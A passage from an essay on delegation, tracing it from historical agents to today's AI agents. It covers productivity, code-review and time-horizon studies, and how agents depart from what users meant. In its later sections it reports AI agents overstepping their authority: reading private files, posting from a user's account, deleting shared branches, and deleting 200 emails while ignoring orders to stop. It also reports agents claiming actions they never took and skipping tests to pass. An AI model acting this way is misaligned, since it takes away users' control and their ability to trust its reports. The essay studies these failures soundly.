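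Scholars dispute whether the traders behaved this way. In 2012 Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, called the claim "untenable". They argued that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their delegates. But they accepted that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally.

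Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, defended the contrast he had drawn between these traders and the merchants of Genoa, who relied more on courts and on reputation between pairs of traders. His earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, had given the law a marginal role in long-distance trade. In *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, Greif summarises his position as the view that courts and reputation both generally matter, and that their relative importance depends on the setting. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, suggests that treating the traders as a network could reconcile some of the evidence. If a few well-connected merchants linked several close-knit groups, news of a theft could spread widely even if the traders didn't all belong to a single coalition.

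Both sides accept that reputation restrained some delegates, and they disagree mainly about how far the punishment spread. Even on Greif's account, a merchant who hired only within the coalition had to pass over able outsiders. The method also required delegates whom others could recognise years later and who cared about their future income. A user can delete an AI agent and start another under a new name. The agent's provider is easier to recognise and has sales to lose, so reputation is more likely to discipline the provider than the software.

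### The chartered company

A Roman partnership dissolved when a partner died, went bankrupt or withdrew, and a partner could not transfer a share to someone else. The Dutch East India Company, which the Dutch government chartered in 1602, solved both problems. Investors could sell their shares on the Amsterdam exchange, so the company kept its ships and contracts while its owners changed. Zwalve calls it the first joint-stock company and says it was formed to limit the liability of its directors and investors and to raise money for voyages that few people would finance alone.

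A company can own property, but it can act only through people. The directors of the Dutch East India Company relied on officials in Asia, whom a letter might take most of a year to reach. The directors tried to control them with written instructions, account books, oaths and the threat of dismissal, but employees still traded illegally for themselves on a large scale. Adam Smith saw a similar weakness in directors themselves, and argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that people who manage other people's money can't be expected to watch over it as anxiously as their own.

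Some of the worst harm came from employees who were serving the Dutch East India Company. In 1621 its soldiers, under the governor-general Jan Pieterszoon Coen, killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to secure the nutmeg monopoly the directors wanted. A loyal delegate can therefore extend the principal's power while doing terrible harm to others, and better monitoring by the principal would not have protected the islanders.

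### The software agents of the 1990s

Software began to take over small parts of this work in the 1990s. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert, cites an influential 1995 definition by the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who described agents as systems that act by themselves, communicate with other agents, respond to their surroundings and pursue goals. The programs of the time were far more limited than today's.

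Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued for software agents in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994). She described programs that sorted email, scheduled meetings, and selected news and music. The email program recorded what its user did with each message. When a new message arrived, it found similar ones, predicted what the user would do, and calculated a confidence level for the prediction.

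The user set two confidence thresholds. The program acted alone when its confidence was above the "do-it" threshold, made a suggestion when it was between the two, and did nothing when it was below the "tell-me" threshold. With thresholds of 80 and 30 per cent, for example, a program that was 60 per cent confident would suggest filing a message under "Travel" and wait. Maes expected users to give the program more freedom as they saw its suggestions improve, much as they would with a new assistant. A new program had no examples to learn from. It could ask other users' programs for advice, but those users might have different habits.

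Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, objected in his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation* that people would lower themselves to suit such programs. He argued that a program has a crude picture of its user's interests, and that a user who sees the world through its selections gets an equally crude picture of the world. Users may then simplify their tastes and habits until the program seems to understand them, and mistake the result for intelligence in the software. He also expected advertisers to try to influence people's agents instead of persuading people directly.

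Lanier did not support his argument with measurements, and part of it depended on how limited the software was. A tenant can now tell an agent in ordinary language that they want their deposit back but also want to stay on good terms with the landlord, without having to fit that wish into a category. His objection still applies if the tenant stops forming such wishes because the agent always proposes a reasonable plan first.

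In 1997 Maes debated Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland at two conferences. Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, in which users act on visible objects, see the results immediately and can reverse them. His laboratory's FilmFinder showed films as dots on a chart, and users moved sliders to narrow the selection. He argued that people want to feel that they have mastered a task and are responsible for the result, and that an agent working out of sight is harder to predict. Maes replied that people had more to do than they could manage by hand, and that many lacked the training or time to control complicated software at every step. She also said that users did not have to choose between the two, because an agent could work alongside an ordinary interface that they could return to at any time.

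Shneiderman and Maes moved closer together during their debate, and both accepted that automated processes could run beneath controls that users understood. A tenant looking for a new flat might well prefer Shneiderman's sliders, because seeing the alternatives helps them decide what they want. But sliders are little help when a landlord replies after four days with a partial offer. Maes had the better argument about work that continues while the user is away, although Shneiderman's demand for predictability becomes more important there, because the user can't see a mistake as it happens.

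### Tools, human delegates, companies and AI agents compared

Today's AI agents resemble human delegates more than the earlier software did. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, think they could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. The resemblance is in the work, however, and AI agents differ from human delegates in much else:

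| | Tool | Human delegate | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | The tool's price and someone's time to use it | Another wage, plus recruitment and training | Legal fees, capital and staff | Mainly more computing |
| Speed | Depends on its user at each step | Human pace, with breaks | The pace of its staff and approvals | Often faster than a person, at any hour |
| Copying | Easy for many tools, but each copy needs a user | Impossible | It can open branches but must staff them | Quick and exact, including any faults |
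| Own interests | None | Pay, career, conscience, freedom | Those of its investors and managers | Disputed, but its aims may differ from the user's, and its provider has interests |
| Ability to refuse | None | Can object or resign, though a slave did so at great risk | Its directors or staff can refuse | Declines some requests, largely because of its training |
| Ability to be punished | None | Dismissal, damages, prison | Fines, loss of licence, dissolution | None in law, though people can retrain it or switch it off |
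| Claim to a share of the proceeds | None | Wages or commission, but for a slave only what the owner allowed | Keeps its profits or pays them to investors | None, though the provider may charge a fee |

Cost, speed and ease of copying most affect how much people can do through an agent. A lawyer who charges 300 dollars an hour would use up a tenant's 1,200-dollar deposit in four hours, so a claim that size is rarely worth hiring a lawyer for. An AI agent can make it worth pursuing, and a tenants' association could run a thousand copies to write letters for a thousand claims. But if the agent misreads a standard clause in the lease, all thousand letters may contain the same error, whereas a thousand lawyers would make more varied mistakes.

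How faithfully a delegate acts depends on its interests and on what it gains from the result. A principal can offer a human delegate a commission, just as Roman owners offered slaves a route to freedom. An AI agent handling a tenant's deposit has no use for a share of the money, so it has no reason to steal it, but the tenant also can't make the agent more careful by promising it 10 per cent. Its fidelity has to come from its training and instructions, and from whatever the provider gains by serving the tenant well.

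A delegate's speed and ability to refuse both affect how much control the principal has. A Roman owner who heard that a manager was making bad bargains could post a notice warning customers before they arrived the next day, but an AI agent may make many agreements in that time. A delegate who refuses an order reduces the principal's control but can protect other people, and officials and soldiers have sometimes restrained rulers this way. An AI agent can refuse too, but copies with the same training are likely to refuse the same things, so asking another copy is a poor substitute for asking a second person.

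Answerability depends on who can pay or suffer a penalty. A court can order a dishonest lawyer or a company to pay damages, but not an AI agent. The Roman rule for appointed managers addresses this by making the principal liable for contracts made within the appointment, and modern agency law often has a similar effect for human delegates. Such a rule gives a tenant who acts through an agent a reason to choose it carefully, but it does not help the landlord if the tenant has no money.

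Each of these precedents differs from an AI agent in some way. The Roman slave was a person whom the owner wronged, whatever the business earned, and the arrangement worked partly because the slave hoped to be freed from that wrong. A Maghribi trader kept the same character and memory from one voyage to the next, but a provider can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight and keep the agent's name. The agent's record of honest dealing then belongs to different software. Unlike an AI agent, a company can hold property and pay a fine, and its staff can testify about why they acted. Maes's email program is the closest technical ancestor, but its mistakes usually left a message in the wrong folder, where the user could find it. An AI agent that settles the tenant's claim for 700 dollars may have made an agreement that the landlord can enforce.

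## How much more people and organisations get done

An AI agent can write a tenant's letter in two minutes, but the tenant still has to spend time explaining the dispute, reading the letter and correcting any mistakes. Delegating a task gets more done only if this work takes less time than doing the task, or if the person could not have done it at all.

### When delegating saves time

Delegation saves a person time, on average, when

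*s* + *c* + (1 − *p*)*r* < *t*

Here *t* is the time the person would need to do the task alone, *s* the time to specify it, *c* the time to check the result, *p* the chance that the result is acceptable, and *r* the time to repair it if it is not. The agent's working time does not count, as long as the person can do something else meanwhile.

Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. Specifying it for an agent takes 5 minutes and checking the result takes 10. The agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and when it fails the person has to do the whole task by hand. Delegating then takes 5 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes on average, which saves 33 minutes. If checking takes 25 minutes and the agent succeeds only half the time, delegating takes an average of 5 + 25 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 minutes and saves nothing.

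When a failure means redoing the whole task, *r* equals *t* and the condition simplifies to *p* > (*s* + *c*)/*t*. The agent's success rate must exceed the time spent specifying and checking as a share of the time the person would take to do the task. That share is 25 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. Delegation therefore suits long tasks that are quick to describe and check, such as finding every two-bedroom flat under a certain rent, where a person can open the listings and look. Writing a legal argument is less suitable, because someone has to look up each case it cites.

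The condition also assumes that checking catches every error. If *m* is the chance that a result is faulty and the check misses it, and *L* is the time the error takes to fix later, the average time becomes *s* + *c* + (1 − *p* − *m*)*r* + *mL*. In the 27-minute example, suppose the check misses a quarter of the failures, so that *m* is 0.05. The average is then 24 minutes plus 0.05*L*, and delegating no longer saves time if a missed error takes more than 12 hours to fix. Without the check, the average is 5 minutes plus 0.2*L*, so the 10-minute check saves time if a missed error takes more than about two hours to fix.

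Short tasks leave little time to save. *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested 73 students on 16 small jobs in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Some students had only the ordinary interface, some also had an AI assistant, and some were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. The last group averaged 5.7 clicks and 46.6 seconds per task, compared with 10.0 clicks and 48.2 seconds for students without the assistant. The difference in time could easily be due to chance. The timings included wording the request, waiting for the assistant and checking what it had done. Even the students told to rely on the assistant often didn't use it, so the experiment is better evidence about having an assistant available than about delegating everything to it.

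### The length of task an agent can complete

The best-known estimates of how *p* varies with the size of a task come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives time horizons, in human working time, for 80 per cent success as well as for 50 per cent. The usual method assumes that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

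*p* = 1/(1 + (*T*/*h*)^*b*)

*T* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *T* equals *h*, *p* is one half. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80 per cent of 10-hour tasks.

Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its main finding, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The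 length of task that models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing a 40-hour task, and failure means starting again. Under the simplified condition, delegating still saves time if specifying the task and checking the result take less than 20 hours in total. So an agent that often fails can be very useful, provided the user can recognise a failure quickly.

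Agents have improved most in the kinds of work where failures are easiest to recognise. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes rapid progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker results where success takes judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding on someone's behalf whether to sue a landlord is closer to these judgment tasks than to coding.

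The exact horizons are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide partly because the test then contained few very long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours might really be 17 hours or 92.

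The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

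Horizons inferred from benchmarks are also much longer than those seen in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios depend on how Naam converted a different index of model ability into horizons, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by the conversion alone.

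### Why activity grows more than finished results

Saving time on one task speeds up a whole project only in part. If a fraction *f* of the work goes to an agent that does it *k* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

The work an agent doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project gets, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If an agent does half the work ten times as fast, the project speeds up by 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. An infinitely fast agent would only raise that to 2, because a person still has to do the other half. These figures assume that the person's half stays the same size. If reviewing the agent's output makes that half a fifth larger, the speedup drops from 1.8 to about 1.5 times.

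The review problem is clearest in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the product. Active developers averaged 21.2 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

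AI may have caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person began using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. Two other statistical methods gave smaller effects that were not significant at the 5 per cent level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers who used AI most roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause of it.

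Pull requests across the company rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share they commented on in writing fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. In the time-saving condition, the company kept *c* down by letting software do much of the checking, and accepted an unknown *m*. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which argues against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure doesn't capture faults that surface months later, or working code that nobody on the staff understands.

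He and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry, because the company paid for AI tools without limits and had many new projects. The gain was a statistically insignificant 12 per cent in code repositories created before 2022, against 44 per cent in newer ones. The company's spending on its main AI tool rose from 42 to 856 dollars per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and its spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

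Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after adjustment for who had contributed them. Among contributors classed as fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. The number of agents one person can supervise thus already limits output in practice.

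Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from lines of code to software that people use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Their estimates combine tools that complete code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended:

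| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Amount after adopting all three kinds of tool, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Much of the growth in code therefore never turned into a new version that users could install. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people in the later stages, who have to review changes, combine them and decide what to publish. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh human effort. How easily one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. A value of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With equal weights on the two inputs,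 an elasticity of 0.25 gives

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is the output of a stage, *X* the work arriving from the stage before and *H* the human effort. If *X* rises from 1 to 10 while *H* stays at 1, *Y* rises only from 1 to 1.26. More code than that adds almost nothing. A team that doubled both inputs would double its output.

More software does not guarantee more use either. Demirer and colleagues found that new applications increased from mid-2025 across four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, though the rise was sharp in some and slight in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them did not reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Ratings and downloads also don't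 cover software that companies build for themselves, where some of the gains may lie.

Counts of finished software can also overstate AI's effect. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) shows that packages for the Python programming language now get about 13 updates in their first year, compared with 6 for packages created in 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, and automatic publishing tools could explain much of the rise.

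Researchers disagree about who gains most. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside developers raised commits by 217 per cent among the least active quarter and 62 per cent among the most active. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in a study of about 160,000 developers, only experienced programmers became more productive, although the less experienced used AI more. These findings can both be true, because the first compares developers by activity and the second by experience. Percentage gains also look larger for less active developers, since one extra commit a week is a 100 per cent gain for someone who used to make one. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. They also cite a field study in which experienced open-source developers were 19 per cent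 slower with AI, but that study used tools from early 2025.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which concerns results more directly than any count of code. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concludes that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. If the estimate is right, an organisation that builds its work around agents can turn much more of its agents' activity into results than the typical developer on GitHub does.

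### Things that were out of reach

All these studies compare people with their own earlier output or with others doing the same work, so they are poorly suited to measuring what someone achieves for the first time. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for releases, for example, leaves out most of the developers because they had published nothing in the weeks before adopting AI. This excludes anyone who published a first program with an agent's help.

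The time-saving condition does not apply to such a person, because there is no *t* to compare with. The alternative to delegating is that nothing happens. What matters then is whether

*pV* − *w*(*s* + *c*) − *mL* > 0

where *V* is the value of success, *w* is the value of an hour of the person's time, and *L* is now the loss, in money, from an error that slips through. Suppose the tenant would never pursue a deposit of 1,200 dollars alone. An agent has a 50 per cent chance of recovering it, needs three hours of the tenant's attention at 25 dollars an hour, and has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake that costs 2,000 dollars. The expected gain is 600 − 75 − 100 = 425 dollars. An agent that fails half the time would be a poor replacement for a good lawyer, but it is a considerable improvement on having no one.

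Saving time can also lead people to do things they would otherwise skip. Almost anyone could dispute a wrongful bank charge of 30 dollars, but few people will spend two hours on it. If an agent cuts that to ten minutes, the dispute becomes worthwhile. Pattison and colleagues list errands of this kind, including challenging unfair charges, managing subscriptions and comparing the standard terms of contracts. They add that agents could find users with the same grievance and help them complain together.

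Many websites are hard for people with disabilities to use. In 2025 the accessibility organisation WebAIM found detectable accessibility failures on about 95 per cent of a million home pages. Common failures include form fields without labels and images without a text description, which can make a page hard or impossible to use with a screen reader, software that reads pages aloud. An agent can often work out from the layout what an unlabelled button does and press it, so a blind user can complete a purchase on a site that wasn't made accessible.

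But a user who cannot inspect the page also has trouble checking what the agent chose. In *Morae* (2025), Peng and colleagues describe a blind or low-vision participant who asked an agent to buy the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the other flavours or the better ratings. Peng and colleagues built an agent that pauses at such points and asks the user. In their tests, blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks with it than with ordinary agents, and their choices matched their preferences better.

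Website owners can also remove this kind of access. Pattison and colleagues point out that Amazon, WhatsApp and other large platforms restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that platforms often treat an agent acting for a user like any other bot. If a site blocks the agent, a sighted customer can go back to clicking, but a blind customer may have no other way to use the site.

Difficulty reading can be a similar barrier. Dizon and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people with low literacy used a conversational search tool to find health information they could not find with an ordinary search form. The tool only searched, so the trial is better evidence for conversational interfaces than for handing over whole errands.

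In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans received too little or no legal help for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Cheap agents could take on many of these problems, but people without legal training are less likely to notice an agent's mistakes, so *m* is higher for them than for a lawyer using the same agent. Judges in many countries have caught people representing themselves citing cases that an AI system had invented.

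Advertising is not a reliable guide to how well such services work. The US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer", and alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay's software was much weaker than today's agents, so its failings are not evidence against them. A trial that gave agents to some tenants and not to others, and counted deposits recovered and cases lost, would settle whether agents help. Counting letters sent would measure output rather than results, as counting lines of code does.

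Very small firms lack staff because they cannot afford them. A baker who works alone has nobody to chase unpaid invoices, apply for a grant or build a website. An agent can do some of each task for less than a part-time wage. He and colleagues' study suggests that AI can also help when the obstacle is time. Managers' output of pull requests rose by about 86 per cent after they adopted AI, the largest gain of any group, and many of them had written little code before.

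AI help is less useful to business owners who can't judge it. In a randomised trial in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners an AI assistant that offered business advice. It had no clear effect on average, because owners whose businesses had been doing well gained from it, while those whose businesses had been struggling did worse. The assistant only gave advice. An agent that also carried out the work might help owners who lack time to follow advice, but it could equally carry out a bad plan faster.

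A small firm's results also depend on its customers. In the app marketplaces, many more people could publish an app, but the total use of new apps did not grow, which suggests how this can limit the gains. A baker's new website will bring in fewer extra orders if every other baker in town has one too. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their numbers may not apply to other fields, so neither 1.3 times nor 17 times is a safe guess for the bakery.

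## How instructions become actions and how users keep control

An AI agent that gets more done extends a person's agency only if the results are ones the person meant to bring about. An instruction like "Get my deposit back" leaves the agent to decide most of what it will do over the next three weeks. Users can limit those decisions, approve them, interrupt the agent or review its work afterwards, but all of this takes some of the attention they hoped to save by delegating.

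### From a short instruction to a finished errand

Suppose the tenant types "Get my deposit back, but keep it friendly". The tone matters because the tenant's sister rents from the same landlord. The tenant doesn't mention her, so the agent starts with only part of the intended meaning.

The agent fills gaps in the instruction using its context and its training. The context includes details such as the lease, old emails and saved preferences. Training, which the provider shapes, gives the agent a sense of what people usually want. Letters about withheld deposits often cite the law and set a deadline, so the agent may treat a politely worded threat to go to court as friendly enough, even though the tenant wanted no threat.

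The agent then chooses how to carry out the instruction. To prove that the tenant paid for a professional clean, it finds a bank statement in the mailbox and attaches it to a letter. The statement shows the payment, but also the tenant's salary and pharmacy bills. The instruction did not forbid sending the statement, and doing so may well help recover the deposit.

The agent can distort the tenant's meaning again when it acts, because it has to fit the tenant's situation to whatever a website accepts. An online court form might offer claimants only "no reply" and "refused to pay", although this landlord has offered 900 dollars. The agent picks "refused to pay", which is not quite true.

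Finally, the tenant reads a summary: "Your landlord has agreed to return $900 and the matter is closed." This may be accurate, but it leaves out that closing the matter gave up the other $300 and that the landlord has seen the bank statement.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar gaps in programming. One user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project. The agent set about deleting versions on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve.

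### Why no instruction covers every case

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't state what the parties should do in every situation that might arise. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because people can't foresee everything and even the foreseeable cases take too long to write down. If the deposit dispute raises ten questions with two possible answers each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The tenant can't always deal with the questions one at a time, because the answers depend on each other. For example, a $900 offer may be acceptable only if it comes with a good reference.

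The key issue in an incomplete contract is who decides what the contract doesn't cover. When a user's instructions don't cover a situation, the AI agent decides unless it stops to ask.

Asking about everything would defeat the purpose. Suppose the tenant could handle the dispute alone in six hours. If the agent faces 60 choices and asks about each, and the tenant needs five minutes to read the background and answer, the questions take five hours. A better rule is to ask only when

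*qL* > *a*

where *q* is the chance that the agent would choose differently from the user, *L* is the loss if it does, and *a* is the cost of the question. At 25 dollars an hour, a five-minute question costs the tenant about 2 dollars. Whether to send a letter on Monday or Tuesday isn't worth asking about, even if the agent has no idea which the tenant prefers. Whether to accept 900 dollars is worth asking about even if the agent is 95 per cent sure of the answer, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 300 dollars comes to 15 dollars. Maes's email program in the 1990s compared only its confidence with a threshold, which works when all mistakes are about equally cheap.

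But the agent has to estimate *q* and *L* itself. An agent with no record of the sister will underestimate the harm a harsh letter could do, so it won't ask about the tone. Asking would help most when the agent can't tell that it's missing information.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents do things their users have not authorised. The team, mainly from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they wrote down the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions exceed it. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. The agent may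 read the forum, but it exceeds its authority if it posts there from the user's account, even if it then reports the correct fix.

The agents worked in a sandbox, a simulated environment with its own mail, files and services. They could always take the unauthorised action but never needed to. A simulated user answered their questions but volunteered no information. Zhang and colleagues tested four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3), each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

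Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3, both run with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness. Some violations disclosed private information, committed money or destroyed data, while others did no direct harm beyond going further than the user had allowed. In one run, the user wanted a target figure from the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside it and read a private finance file.

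Zhang and colleagues generalize too far when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, and everyday errands may give agents fewer occasions to do so. Their rate could also be too low, because they counted only the violations they had listed in advance and limited each run to five minutes and 35 steps, while an errand that lasts three weeks offers many more chances to go wrong.

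In the study, models that completed more tasks were no better at respecting limits, and 19.1 per cent of completed runs included a violation. More reasoning made almost no difference to the violation rate overall, which was 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures, but in only 17.6 per cent when someone had planted malicious instructions. Developers have worked hard to make agents resist such attacks, so agents may have learned to avoid obvious dangers better than to stay within a mandate.

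The ordinary pressures could arise in the deposit case. The tenant might write "deal with the landlord" without saying how far to go, or ask for a quick settlement and the full amount without saying which matters more. An instruction from last year's dispute might still be in the agent's memory. While searching the mailbox, the agent might find an overdue electricity bill and pay it. The landlord's assistant might write that tenants normally send copies of their passports.

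Evaluators sometimes disagree about where the limit lies. One simulated user asked the agent to send someone the dates of a series of shows, and the agent added the venue, city and ticket type. A human reviewer thought this exceeded the request, but the AI judge that scored the runs did not. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs the reviewer checked.

In 31.8 per cent of runs, agents asked the user a question before finishing. They overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. Asking may not have caused the whole difference, since an agent cautious enough to ask may be cautious in other ways. The simulated user also knew exactly what they wanted and replied at once, whereas a real tenant may be unsure or slow to reply.

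### What users complain about

Exceeding authority is only one way to depart from what a user meant. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for others in 163,487 posts that people made in eight Reddit communities about AI between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model to sort the posts, they found 4,367 that described problems with how an agent had handled a delegated task. They divided the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 types and seven groups:

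| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | The agent departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports an action it never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | The agent takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent flatters the user or sounds too certain |
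| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names to a stranger |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent makes a program pass its tests by skipping them |

These shares describe complaints, not how often each failure happens. About three-quarters of the posts that described failures came from three programming communities, and people tend to post about whatever surprised or annoyed them. So Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each of them descriptions of five types of failure. How often a type appeared on Reddit was not correlated with how many of these users had experienced it. Users' recall was also unreliable. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the survey had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

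The types of failure that participants rated most serious, such as bypassing a security control, also tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. If they are right, users who rely on noticing problems will catch an agent's flattery more reliably than its unauthorised actions. The evidence is modest, because only 14 to 17 people rated each type and many had to imagine the failure.

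Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from about 31 to 21 per cent of complaints, while problems with stopping and resources became more common. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, and that users have responded by giving them longer, more complex tasks.

### The deleted inbox

A case from February 2026 shows how an explicit limit can fail. Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of superintelligence alignment and safety research, had tried the open-source agent OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then connected her real inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Yue posted screenshots of herself ordering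 it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. Yue says she lost emails, not the files from her Mac that Axios mentioned.

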